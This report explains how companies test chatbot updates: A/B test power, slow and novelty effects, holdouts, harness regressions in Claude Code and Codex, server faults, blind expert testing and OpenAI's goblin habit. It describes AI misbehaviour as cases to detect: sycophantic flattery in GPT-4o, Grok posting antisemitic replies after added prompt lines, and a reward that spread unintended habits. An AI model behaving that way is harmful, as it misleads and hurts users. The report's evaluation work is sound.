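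An experiment at Facebook shows how much precision a subgroup analysis can lose. Since 2013, the company has shown no ads to a random 0.5% of users. For *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Collis, Brynjolfsson and colleagues surveyed 53,166 people with and without ads, and measured how much money they would want to give up Facebook for a month. People who saw ads wanted $0.90 less, with a 95% interval from $3.06 less to $1.25 more. In the United States, the interval ran from $12.82 less to $4.07 more, nearly four times as wide. A difference that would have been obvious in the full sample could easily have gone unnoticed among Americans.

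### Effects that change over time

Using a product can change how people respond to it, so the first week of a test may not be typical. A novelty effect is an early response that fades as people get used to a change.

*Novelty and Primacy* (Sadeghi, Gupta et al., 2021) describes a test in which Microsoft replaced a button on the MSN homepage that opened Outlook.com with one that opened its Mail app. Clicks rose by 28%, but the increase shrank rapidly from day to day. The researchers believe people kept clicking because they expected the button to work as before, then stopped once they learned it had changed. Microsoft ended the test early to avoid annoying more people. A new version of a chatbot could similarly get more messages in its first week because its answers were confusing and people had to ask again.

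Other effects take longer to appear. It may take months for someone to become dependent on a chatbot or to stop discussing problems with friends. Experiments on the music service Pandora show how slowly some habits change. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) studied almost 35 million listeners, who heard different amounts of advertising. A seminar abstract from the Toulouse School of Economics (2019) reports that, after 21 months, listeners were three times as sensitive to the amount of advertising as a month-long test would have suggested. *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues* describes a second Pandora experiment, in which the effect on listening took more than a year to settle.

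These experiments concern adverts, and reliance on a chatbot may develop faster or slower. But a short test can miss much of an effect that develops slowly. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report the experience of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. They say that on social media, a change to the ranking of posts can take around a month to have half its eventual effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its full size along a simple exponential curve, only about 15% of it has appeared after seven days. Detecting 15% of an effect takes about 45 times as many users as detecting all of it.

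An early result that understates the later effect is less dangerous than one that points in the wrong direction. The experts largely agreed that such reversals are rare, and that published examples make them look more common because reversals are interesting. Meta's chatbot tests provide some support for this, though only over very short periods. Li and colleagues compared results after three and seven days, and no effect that was significant at both points changed direction.

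*Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, a Netflix study by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), used the first 14 days of data to predict average results over 63 days. The predictions and the actual results gave the same statistical conclusion about 95% of the time. The early data never supported launching a change that had a significantly negative effect over the full period.

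This is good evidence that short tests are usually adequate at Netflix, but the 95% figure is less impressive than it looks. About 79% of the 63-day results were not significant, so always predicting no significant effect would have been right that often. The early data identified only 65% of the changes that the full period supported launching. The 63-day averages also included the first 14 days, which made agreement more likely, and 63 days may be too short for slow effects to appear.

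The exceptions matter more for sycophancy. Sigerson and colleagues found that reversals were more common when companies changed how they judged the quality of content. Facebook, for example, weakened its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month, these users were more active by most measures, but after two years they were less active. YouTube, by contrast, ranked "trashy" videos lower. Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but after three months it was higher than that of a comparison group.

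People may enjoy flattery at first and later find it worthless, as with clickbait. If so, a chatbot company has more reason to worry about reversals than the general record suggests. But flattery could also keep people coming back for years, and then even a long test that measured return visits would not reveal the harm.

### Predicting long-term effects from short tests

Companies that can't wait for long-term results often predict them from a short-term measure or combination of measures, called a surrogate. These predictions are valid only under strong assumptions. *Many Hands Make Light Work* (2026) explains two of them, surrogacy and comparability.

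Surrogacy means that, among people with the same short-term results, the version they used makes no further difference to the long-term outcome. Suppose two users return to a chatbot on five days in the first week. The first user's version helps him finish his work, and the second user's version tells him his colleagues are jealous of him. If users like the second tend to be lonelier six months later, surrogacy fails, because the same number of return visits goes with different long-term outcomes in the two arms.

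Comparability means the relationship between short-term and long-term results is the same in the new test as in the data used to learn it. It might fail if past updates increased return visits by giving better answers and a new one increases them through flattery. A participant in the workshop described by Sigerson and colleagues gave a simpler example. A team that has seen activity after seven days predict activity after 60 days might start sending notifications every seven days. This would raise early activity without producing the lasting interest it used to predict.

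Sigerson and colleagues recommend checking surrogates against at least a few long experiments. They also warn that the confidence intervals on predictions can be misleadingly narrow because they do not account for the possibility that the assumptions are wrong.

### Measuring how a product changes people

*Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads* (2015) describes a method Google used to measure slow changes in how people respond to search ads. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang wanted to know whether seeing certain ads makes people more or less willing to click on ads in future. Running an A/B test for longer isn't enough to answer this, because if clicks fall in the third month, people may have changed their habits or that month's ads may have been less appealing.

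They solved this by showing both groups the same ads for a period after the test. Any remaining difference between the groups must then come from what they experienced during the test. A chatbot company could give one group a more flattering version for three months, then move both groups to the same version and compare how often people ask it for reassurance. The company would have to clear or match the chatbot's stored memories, or the two groups would still receive different replies.

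This design gives no results until the test is over. To track changes during the test, Google also drew a fresh random group each day from a pool of people who normally saw the old version, and showed them the new version for that day only. It compared them with people who had seen the new version throughout. Both groups saw the same version that day, so a difference between them reflected what they had seen before.

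*Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) found that the quality of the ads people had previously seen or clicked on Google changed their willingness to click. That willingness gradually approached a new level during tests that usually lasted about three months. Short tests might have favoured more ads, since they would have counted the extra clicks but not the later loss of interest. Partly because of these findings, Google reduced the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

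Long tests can mislead too. *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* (Dmitriev, Frasca and colleagues, 2016) discusses survivorship bias, among other problems. This bias arises when only some people remain to the end. Suppose 1,000 people try a new version, 800 like it, and 100 of the other 200 leave. Satisfaction among those who remain is 89%, even though only 80% of the original group liked it. The company should therefore try to follow everyone it assigned to each version, including people who stopped using the chatbot.

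### Faults the control arm shares

An A/B test measures only the difference between two versions. If 10% of replies in both arms are sycophantic, the test will show no difference, just as it would if none were. The March version of GPT-4o was apparently already sycophantic, so it would have been a poor control arm. To find a fault that both versions share, evaluators have to measure how common it is in each arm and compare that rate with a standard.

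Small regressions can also build up over several releases. If 0.07% of users showed signs of psychosis or mania and each of ten updates increased that share by a tenth, it would reach 0.18%. An A/B test with 100,000 users per arm would detect the first increase only about 8% of the time. If the company then launched the update, the worse version would become the control arm for the next test.

Comparing the tenth update directly with the original version would take only about 16,000 users per arm, because the test would measure the whole increase at once. So a company could run ten fairly large tests, find nothing in most of them, and miss a change that one much smaller test would probably have detected.

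Measuring the rate of a behaviour over time is an alternative, but changes in the measurement can look like changes in the chatbot. OpenAI says its future estimates may not be directly comparable with its October 2025 figures, because it will keep refining its definitions and methods. Scoring a stored sample of old conversations with each new detector would help separate changes in the measurement from changes in the chatbot.

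### What a better test would include

The number of users a test needs depends on how rare the harm is. A few thousand may be enough to detect a common fault, but a company that wants to rule out a small increase in a rare harm needs millions. With enough users, it can run a non-inferiority test, which requires evidence that the new version is not worse than the old one by more than a margin set in advance.

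To detect slow effects and gradual drift, a company can keep a random holdout group on an older version while everyone else receives updates. If OpenAI held back 0.5% of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users, the same share Facebook used for its ad-free group, the holdout would contain 4 million people. If cases were identified accurately, that would be enough to detect a rise from 0.07% to 0.077%.

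A holdout has more drawbacks for a chatbot than for a page without ads, because the company has to keep running an old model and withhold improvements from the people who use it. Leaving them without an urgent safety fix would be hard to justify, so the company would sometimes have to update the holdout too. A six-month holdout would be a reasonable compromise. At the pace of GPT-4o's major updates, it would have covered two or three. The company could not tell from the result which update caused a problem, but it could then test them separately.

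Before the test begins, the company should also choose a few groups to examine separately. Heavy users are an obvious choice because they had the worst average outcomes in the month-long study by OpenAI and MIT. The company can identify them from their use before the test, so the new version cannot affect who belongs to the group. New users are also worth including because they are still forming habits, and a version that suits people who already like the chatbot may affect them differently.

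Measuring a fault directly can make a test far more sensitive. If an update raises the share of sycophantic replies from 5% to 10%, a company that grades one random reply from each user needs only about 430 users per arm to detect the increase. Detecting a resulting change in a rare harm could take thousands of times as many. But a count of sycophantic replies doesn't measure how much they hurt anyone, so the company also needs to follow up with users.

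The follow-up should include more than usage, because a drop in usage may not mean that people value the product less. People who saw ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook than people in its ad-free group. When Collis's team directly measured how much people valued Facebook, it found no significant difference between the groups, although the study could not reliably detect differences smaller than about a tenth of Facebook's value to its users.

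## When the tested system differs from the one people use

A company can measure the right things on enough people and still reach the wrong conclusion if it tests a different system from the one it releases. The software around a chatbot's model, known as the harness, includes the system prompt, memory, context handling and default settings. A change to the harness can make a chatbot behave worse even if the model's weights, the numbers it learned in training, stay the same.

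Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* treats a test of an agent, a model that uses tools over many steps, as a test of both the model and its harness. It advises developers to make sure the agent they test works roughly as it does in production. Anthropic's own problems with Claude Code, its coding assistant, suggest that this is harder than it sounds.

### Three changes to Claude Code

Claude Code reads and edits a programmer's files and runs commands on their computer. In early March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that it had got worse. *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which Anthropic published in April, traces the complaints to three changes in the harness. The changes did not affect the company's API, which gives other developers direct access to the same models.

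On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks, from high to medium. At high effort, Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's tests, medium effort gave slightly less intelligent results but was much faster on most tasks. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026), internal evaluations and staff use caught none of the three problems. That slightly overstates the failure here, because the tests did detect a loss of intelligence, but Anthropic wrongly expected users to accept it in return for speed.

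The small average loss may also have hidden a larger loss on difficult tasks, where programmers most need help, but Anthropic hasn't published a breakdown by difficulty.

Users soon reported that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic added notices and an easier way to change the effort level, but most users stayed on medium, the default. People often keep a default whatever they think of the results, so someone looking only at usage data could have mistaken this for approval. After more complaints, Anthropic reversed the change on 7 April.

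The caching bug of 26 March was harder to find. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. It also uses prompt caching, which stores input the servers have already processed to make the next request cheaper and faster. The cache expires after a period of inactivity, and the servers then have to process the whole conversation again. InfoQ reports an extreme example from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team. If a user returned after an hour to a conversation of 900,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read), their next message would use up a significant part of their allowance.

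Anthropic tried to reduce this cost by deleting old reasoning once, when a user came back after more than an hour. A bug made Claude Code delete reasoning on every later turn as well, keeping only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while the model was in the middle of using a tool, the model lost even its reasoning from the current turn. It kept working with less and less record of its reasons, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. The deletions also made the cache useless for later requests, which Anthropic believes is why some users reached their usage limits unusually fast.

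The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated test and use by Anthropic's own staff. A test could expose the bug only if it left a session idle for over an hour and then continued for at least two turns, because the faulty version worked as intended on the first turn after the break. Anthropic called such sessions a corner case, but they were normal for some customers. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, Willison (2026) counted 11 of them on his computer and estimated that he spent more time prompting in old sessions than in new ones.

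Anthropic looked for the bug because users reported problems, and it needed over a week to find and confirm the cause. It released a fix on 10 April, then gave the faulty code to its automated reviewer. When given all the relevant code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 didn't. This is encouraging, but an experiment on one known bug can't show how often the reviewer would raise false alarms.

Anthropic introduced the length limit on 16 April with Opus 4.7, a new model that tended to be verbose. A line in the system prompt instructed the model to write at most 25 words between tool calls and 100 words in a final reply, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic had tested the change internally for several weeks and found no regression in the evaluations it ran. It found the loss only when it ran a broader set of evaluations while investigating the complaints.

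### Removing prompt lines one at a time

The investigators used ablation, which means removing one part of a system to see what difference it makes. For a prompt with *n* lines, a tester can run the full prompt and *n* versions that each omit a different line. If the score rises when a line is missing, that line was probably doing harm. On one evaluation in the broader set, Anthropic found a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and removed the length limit on 20 April.

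A 3% drop on one evaluation is fairly weak evidence of a regression by itself, since running more tests makes it more likely that at least one score will drop by chance. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 agent runs on a standard coding benchmark and found that single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026), the same model and harness scored 6 points higher on another benchmark when the test machines had unlimited computing resources. Anthropic recommends scepticism about leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the test setups match.

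An ablation largely avoids differences in setup if every version runs on the same machines. The drop also appeared in two models, which is reassuring. Anthropic does not report how many runs it made or how uncertain the figure is. Still, removing a line from a prompt takes very little effort, so Anthropic had good reason to act before it was certain.

Removing one line at a time can miss a fault when either of two lines is enough to cause it. Suppose a model scores 80 without lines A and B, but 77 with either or both. Removing only one leaves the score at 77, so both lines appear harmless, and a tester would have to remove them together to find the problem. If the lines did harm only in combination, removing either one would restore the score to 80, and the ablation would identify both.

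Anthropic now plans to run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt and to continue the ablations. It also promised gradual rollouts for changes that might make the model less intelligent.

### Why the complaints seemed inconsistent

The three changes overlapped only briefly and affected different people. The table shows when each was active in 2026.

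| Period | Lower default effort | Reasoning lost after a break | Length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4–25 March | Yes | No | No |
| 26 March–6 April | Yes | Yes | No |
| 7–9 April | No | Yes | No |
| 10–15 April | No | No | No |
| 16–19 April | No | No | Yes |

Two Claude Code users could have disagreed about whether anything was wrong while both describing their own experience accurately. A user who had set the effort to high and never left a session idle would have noticed nothing until 16 April, while one who went back to the previous day's session every morning might have found Claude Code forgetful from 26 March, good for a few days after 10 April, and then worse again.

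Anthropic says it could at first hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in user feedback. Counting all the complaints together made this harder, because the total mixed three faults with different symptoms and dates. Sorting them by software version, effort setting and length of the last break would have been more informative.

Detailed records of what the assistant did can also help reveal regressions. InfoQ describes an independent audit by Stella Laurenzo, who analysed 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. She found that Claude had moved from researching a problem first towards editing files first, and that its reasoning had become shallower. These symptoms closely match the faults Anthropic later described, although Anthropic's account doesn't confirm everything in her report and a change in behaviour isn't always for the worse.

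Anthropic's staff did not reproduce the faults at first, partly because many of them used a separate build for testing new features. Two unrelated changes also hid the caching bug. One was an internal-only experiment with message queues. The other changed how Claude Code displayed the model's thinking, which suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public build.

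### Faults on some of the servers

A fault can also arise in the servers that run the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three such faults that overlapped in August and September 2025.

On 5 August, Anthropic's systems began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer conversations, and these servers gave worse replies. This affected about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests at first. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread traffic across its servers unintentionally sent more requests to these servers. The share reached 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August. About 30% of the people who used Claude Code during this period had at least one message go to one of these servers.

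Even a small share of requests can affect many people, because each person sends many messages. The bad replies were also concentrated in certain conversations, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, later messages were likely to go there too. Some users therefore had a much worse experience than average. Misrouting was rare for customers who reached Claude through other companies' clouds, peaking at 0.18% of requests on Amazon Bedrock and staying below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI.

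A test that sends its questions through the normal route can easily miss a fault like this, because 0.8% of requests barely affect the average. Testing each group of servers separately would reveal the full loss.

The other two faults came from changes on 25 and 26 August. A wrong setting on servers that use Google's TPU chips occasionally made Claude put Thai or Chinese characters in English replies, or make obvious syntax errors in code. The remaining fault was that a shortcut for finding the most probable next tokens sometimes returned completely wrong results. Whether this happened depended on details such as how many requests the chips were processing together, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. Even switching on debugging tools could change the result.

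Anthropic had run benchmarks, safety evaluations and spot checks, and had released changes to small groups first. It says its evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. A model that made an error and then corrected it would get full marks on a coding test that checks only the finished program, even though a user would have had to wait for the correction. Privacy controls also limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made the faults harder to reproduce.

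Anthropic promised more sensitive evaluations and continuous tests on its production systems, which are sensible remedies for misrouted requests. But tests sent through the API couldn't have caught the Claude Code faults of the following spring, because the API was working properly.

### The instructions added to Grok

A few lines in a system prompt can greatly change a chatbot's behaviour. In July 2025, Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, posted antisemitic replies, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

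xAI (2025), the company that makes Grok, blamed an update to code upstream of the chatbot, which had accidentally added a set of old instructions to Grok's prompt. The underlying language model had not changed. xAI said it normally tested a new model by itself, then connected it to the chatbot and tested the whole system, including its prompt, against the range of personas found on X. It did not say whether the faulty update had gone through these tests. The update was live for 16 hours before xAI switched the chatbot off.

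xAI then used ablations to find out which instructions had caused the behaviour, and identified three. One told Grok that it was not afraid to offend people who are politically correct. Another told it to reflect the tone, context and language of a post, and the third to reply like a human and keep the reply engaging. Reflecting the tone of a friendly conversation does no harm, but in a thread full of hate speech it meant adding more. A test of this prompt would therefore need hostile threads as well as friendly ones. After deleting the instructions, xAI simulated the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, to check that the problem was gone.

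About a week later, Grok had a problem with a different cause. Willison (2025) quotes xAI's explanation that when a user asked Grok 4 for its surname, it searched the web because it didn't have one. Its searches picked up the "MechaHitler" meme, and xAI had to adjust the prompt again. The fault depended on what people had written online about the earlier incident, so a test run before that incident could not have found it.

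### Changes that are harmless alone

The length limit in Claude Code hurt coding quality in combination with other prompt changes. OpenAI similarly suspected that several training changes had combined to make GPT-4o sycophantic. To measure an interaction between two changes, a tester has to compare four versions: one with neither change, one with only the first, one with only the second, and one with both. If the test items are independent, detecting an interaction takes about four times as many items in total as detecting an equally large difference between two versions.

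The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. With *n* changes there are *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs, so 10 changes make 45 pairs, and some faults may appear only when three or more changes are combined. OpenAI faced this problem in October 2025, when it investigated complaints about its coding assistant, Codex. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (2025) reports that the team removed over 60 feature flags, which are switches that turn parts of the software on or off, and was removing 80 more. With 140 flags, there are 9,730 pairs.

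Testers can cover every pair of 10 changes with six configurations instead of testing each pair separately. The six include each pair with both changes on, with both off, and with each on while the other is off. The tester leaves all 10 changes off in one configuration, then assigns each change a different one of the 10 possible sets of three from the other five, and turns it on in those three. Any two sets share at least one configuration, and each includes at least one that the other doesn't. Testers can use these few configurations to find a pair that makes the chatbot crash or answer in the wrong language. The method works less well for a 3% drop in score, because the configurations differ in several ways at once and their scores are noisy.

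To detect a small loss, it is usually better to compare the complete new version with the complete old one on the same items. If the new version does worse, the tester can remove changes from it to find the cause.

Changes to a system can hide faults as well as create them. In December 2024, Anthropic added a workaround because its software for TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token. It removed the workaround in August 2025, believing it had fixed the cause. But the workaround had also been masking a deeper fault in the shortcut the software used to find probable tokens, and removing it exposed users to that fault. Companies should therefore test code removals as carefully as additions.

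### What testing the public build can cover

After the Claude Code faults, Anthropic said it would have a larger share of its staff use the exact public build. Staff are then more likely to encounter the same prompt, default settings and bugs as customers, and an internal experiment can't hide a fault from them. OpenAI had gone further during its Codex investigation by moving all its employees to the setup customers used.

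Even on the same build, employees may not use the product as customers do. Few may leave sessions idle overnight, and many may choose a higher effort setting than the default. They also tend to watch what the assistant does. A Reddit user quoted by InfoQ said that a drop in quality is obvious in interactive use but can go unnoticed in an automated pipeline until three tasks later.

The same build can also perform differently on different hardware or in longer sessions. OpenAI tested Codex on each type of hardware and stopped using some older machines after finding slight problems on them. It also found that Codex performed worse the more times a session was compacted. In compaction, Codex summarises a conversation that has nearly filled its context window and starts again from the summary. A growing share of sessions used compaction.

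Average quality can decline without any new fault in the software. Suppose Codex succeeds on 80% of tasks in sessions without compaction and 70% in sessions with it. If the share of tasks in compacted sessions rises from 10% to 30%, overall success falls from 79% to 77%, but a test set of short sessions would show no change.

OpenAI thought the complaints about Codex probably came from a combination of changes in how people used the product and several smaller problems. It found no single large fault that explained the complaints. One of the smaller problems was a bug that made the model switch languages in the middle of a sentence, which affected fewer than 0.25% of sessions.

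The investigation missed at least one fault, which severely affected some users. *Ghost in the Codex Machine* (johnzfitch, 2026) reports that public releases of Codex since 1 October 2025 had removed settings that tell programs where to find software libraries. Programs that needed those settings could silently fall back on much slower methods when Codex ran them. In johnzfitch's benchmark, a calculation that should have taken about 0.24 seconds took 2.7 seconds.

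The fault occurred only in release builds, so a developer using an unreleased build would not have seen it. It also occurred only with certain software setups on the user's computer, so most people using the public build would not have seen it either. OpenAI fixed it in January 2026, more than two months after publishing its findings. In its release notes, OpenAI credits the explanation in johnzfitch's bug report.

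A company can cover more of these cases by testing the public build in old sessions, on every server route and on computers set up like its customers' machines. It can't test every combination, and it still needs some employees to use the next version, because otherwise customers would be the first to use each update for ordinary work.

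## Expert testing and open-ended search for changes

Most of the tests described so far measure faults that somebody has already thought of. Expert testers can find others, because they can change what they ask as soon as a reply seems odd. Developers can also compare versions automatically or have another model probe the new one. Both methods cover far more conversations than a few testers can hold.

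### What testers do that a fixed test cannot

A tester can follow up on a suspicious reply, which a fixed test would only score. Suppose a candidate model reads a dull short story and calls it brave. To find out whether the model would praise anything, the tester sends it a shopping list and says it is a poem. If the model praises that too, the tester might say that a rival wrote it, ask for harsher criticism, or return 20 turns later and ask whether to give up a job to write full time.

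A tester can also compare the chatbot's tone across situations. The chatbot might offer the same sympathetic phrase after a bereavement, a failed exam and a printer fault. Each reply could look fine by itself, but someone who has read all three will notice that the sympathy is formulaic.

Many users test chatbots this way too. *From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 51 volunteers, nearly all of them technical. Of these, 82% said they had "vibe-tested" a model, and 86% had come across a model that felt significantly different from what its benchmark scores suggested. They mostly tried tasks from their own work and compared models' answers side by side. The researchers recruited people on social media, so the survey doesn't show how common the practice is among users in general.

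Itzhak and colleagues concluded from the survey and 40 public comparisons of models that people adapt both what they ask and how they judge the answers. To test whether this matters, they rewrote coding problems to suit particular users and asked language models to judge the answers from those users' point of view. From a beginner's point of view, GPT-5.1 beat GPT-4o in 9% of comparisons on the original problems, 8% on neutrally reworded ones, and 94% on those rewritten for the beginner.

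A tester's choice of prompts can therefore reverse the result. The size of the reversal is less certain because human and language-model judges had poor agreement on answers to the rewritten problems.

### A blind testing session

OpenAI's description of its vibe checks doesn't include a procedure. In a careful session, a coordinator would first put the candidate model and its predecessor in the same harness, with the same system prompt, memory and settings. The coordinator would then toss a coin for each tester to decide which model is labelled A and which B, so that testers can't learn from one another which version is new.

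The tester starts with a few familiar prompts, in case something obvious has changed, then spends most of the session in open conversation. The tester sends both versions the same opening message. Because the conversations then diverge, the tester should reply naturally to each version instead of pasting the same follow-up into both. At least one conversation should be long, and the subjects should range from trivial to painful.

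When something seems wrong, the tester writes it down as a specific claim, such as "A praises weak writing more than B does", and checks it on new material. For example, the coordinator could collect both versions' replies to ten weak poems, remove the labels and ask the tester to pick the more flattering reply in each pair. If the versions were equally flattering, the tester would have only about a 1% chance of picking A in at least nine of the ten pairs.

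The written report gives the claim, the exact prompts and settings, the full conversations, and the number of attempts in which each version showed the fault. It should include the attempts that did not reproduce the fault, since a fault that appears once in 30 tries is different from one that appears every time. The coordinator reveals which version was new only after the tester has submitted the report.

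Experienced testers may recognise the old version anyway. *VibeCheck* (Dunlap, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) identified which of two models had written a reply 80% of the time, using traits such as friendliness and formatting. Those models came from different companies, and successive versions of one model are probably harder to tell apart. Still, the coordinator should ask testers at the end to guess which version was new. If most guess correctly, their opinions may partly reflect what they expected of an update.

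### How far testers agree

A small team will miss many rare faults. If a fault appears in one conversation out of 200, five testers who each hold 20 ordinary conversations have a 39% chance of seeing it. They can improve their chances by steering conversations towards faults, but only if they guess where the faults are. They also get tired. The people who judged answers for Itzhak and colleagues needed about an hour for 12 comparisons, even though the researchers had picked easier ones.

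Testers at AI companies may also share tastes and habits that users don't have. Lambert points out that many people at leading laboratories use carefully written prompts or special versions of a model, which give them better results than an average user gets. Testers could therefore all agree that a chatbot works well and still be wrong about how it responds to someone who types half a sentence on a phone.

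Measuring agreement takes some care, because two testers can agree often just by chance. Suppose each approves 90% of the versions they see. Even if they judged at random, they would agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

*κ* = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is how often they agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree by chance. If these two testers agree 88% of the time, kappa is only 0.33, on a scale where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

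Itzhak and colleagues asked six graduate students to choose between models' answers from the viewpoint of a beginner or an advanced programmer. On the original coding problems, the students agreed with one another 94% of the time, with a kappa of 0.80. That is high for a subjective judgement, but the study covered only 32 comparisons, and the researchers had excluded long answers and cases where the language models acting as judges did not reach a minimum level of agreement. One of the two model pairs also compared Gemini 3 Pro with the much smaller Gemma 3 4B, whereas testers who compare an update with its predecessor usually face closer decisions.

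Agreement was lower on the eight rewritten problems, where the answers were longer. Language models weren't obviously better judges. Across the main experiments, they agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.39.

Jessica thinks experts may notice subtle shifts better than benchmarks or crowds do, but she doesn't expect their views of a model's personality to be stable or to show how risky an update is. It is hard to judge the value of a slight change of tone outside a particular task.

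This objection is fair against a report that a model feels "slightly off", which is roughly what OpenAI's testers said in April 2025. Nobody can check such a report, because it doesn't specify what would prove it wrong. The objection is much weaker against a report that the candidate model encouraged someone to stop taking medication in four conversations out of ten.

### Making the judgement more reliable

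Testers should write their notes before they talk to one another. If the most senior tester speaks first and the others follow, three opinions are worth little more than one. Suppose each of three testers has a 40% chance of noticing a real fault and a 10% chance of raising a false alarm about a sound version. If they work independently, there is a 78% chance that at least one notices a real fault and a 27% chance that at least one raises a false alarm. Requiring at least two to agree cuts the chance of a false alarm to 3%, but it also cuts the chance of detecting a real fault to 35%, so it is better to treat one tester's report as a reason for further tests.

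The team should also include people who don't build models, such as teachers, nurses, speakers of other languages and people who rarely use chatbots. After the April failure, OpenAI said it would sometimes add an opt-in "alpha" phase to get direct feedback from users before a launch. This would add many testers cheaply, although volunteers probably like novelty more than most users do.

Another useful precaution is to have one person write the messages and another judge the replies. The AI researcher John Schulman, whom Lambert quotes, thinks sycophancy probably results when the same person does both in collecting training data. Testers who submit their own poems can be swayed by praise, just as users can.

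A company can find out how reliable its testers are by recording every warning, its severity and what happened later. The record will have gaps, because a company that fixes or withholds a version never learns how users would have reacted to it. The coordinator can fill some of these gaps by occasionally giving testers two copies of the same version to see how often they report a difference that isn't there, or by adding a fault on purpose to see how often they find it.

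### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that people noticed long before anyone understood it. Starting with GPT-5.1, the company's models increasingly mentioned goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. The change appeared without a sharp drop in any evaluation score or a jump in any training metric.

OpenAI first saw the pattern clearly in November 2025, after it launched GPT-5.1. Users had complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so the company began to investigate its verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen the words "goblin" and "gremlin" a few times asked for them to be included in the investigation. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%.

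These figures did not look especially alarming at the time. A word can nearly triple in frequency and still be rare, for example from 4 replies in 100,000 to 11. OpenAI says one "little goblin" in an answer was harmless and even charming. A single comparison between two versions couldn't show that the habit would keep growing.

With GPT-5.4, OpenAI and its users noticed a bigger increase, and the company looked again. This time it found that mentions of the creatures were concentrated among users who had selected ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt told the model to be playful and to enjoy the world's strangeness. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin".

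The Nerdy personality produced 66.7% of the mentions but only 2.5% of responses, so its rate of mentions was about 27 times the average. The rate in all other responses was about a third of the average (33.3/97.5), which makes Nerdy's rate about 78 times the rate elsewhere. Splitting the November count by personality might have led OpenAI to the source months earlier, though the company doesn't report how concentrated the mentions were then.

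To find out why, OpenAI used Codex to compare responses generated during reinforcement learning that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with responses to the same tasks that contained neither word. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it gave higher scores to the responses with those words in 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI audited.

That explained the goblins under Nerdy, but not the third of mentions that came from other responses. OpenAI tracked the words during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt, and found that they increased by nearly the same proportion in both cases, even though it had applied the reward only with the prompt. Its explanation is that some rewarded responses containing creatures became examples for supervised fine-tuning, which made the model produce creatures more readily everywhere. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data found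 many examples with goblins and gremlins, and suspiciously many with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

The explanation is convincing, although OpenAI doesn't report retraining the same model without the Nerdy reward, which would be the most direct check. The company retired the personality in mid-March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. Mentions of creatures fell in GPT-5.4 Thinking. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did, even without the Nerdy personality.

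OpenAI employees noticed GPT-5.5's habit of mentioning goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, asked it to draw a unicorn in text characters and got something that looked more like a goblin. As a stopgap, OpenAI instructed the model in Codex not to mention such creatures "unless it is absolutely and unambiguously relevant to the user's query".

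A few stray mentions of goblins did little harm, but the same process could spread a worse habit, which would be easy to overlook in a reward intended for one optional personality.

### Comparing every word

Counting uses of "goblin" was easy once somebody had suggested the word. Developers can look for changes without such a suggestion by having the old and new versions answer the same prompts and comparing how often every word and phrase appears.

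Detecting a change in how often a chatbot uses a rare word takes a lot of text. Suppose "goblin" appears in 4 of 100,000 replies from the old version and 11 of 100,000 from the new one. If both versions used the word equally often, a split at least this uneven would occur about 12% of the time. At the same observed rates, a million replies from each version would give counts of 40 and 110. If both versions used the word equally often, the chance of a split at least that uneven would be about one in 100 million.

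Comparing thousands of words also produces many false discoveries. Suppose a developer tests 5,000 words, of which 50 have really changed, and the test detects 80% of real changes. At the usual 5% significance level, it will find 40 real changes and about 248 false ones, so 86% of its discoveries will be false. The Bonferroni correction would lower the significance level to 0.001%. This would remove nearly all the false discoveries, but the test would also miss many real changes.

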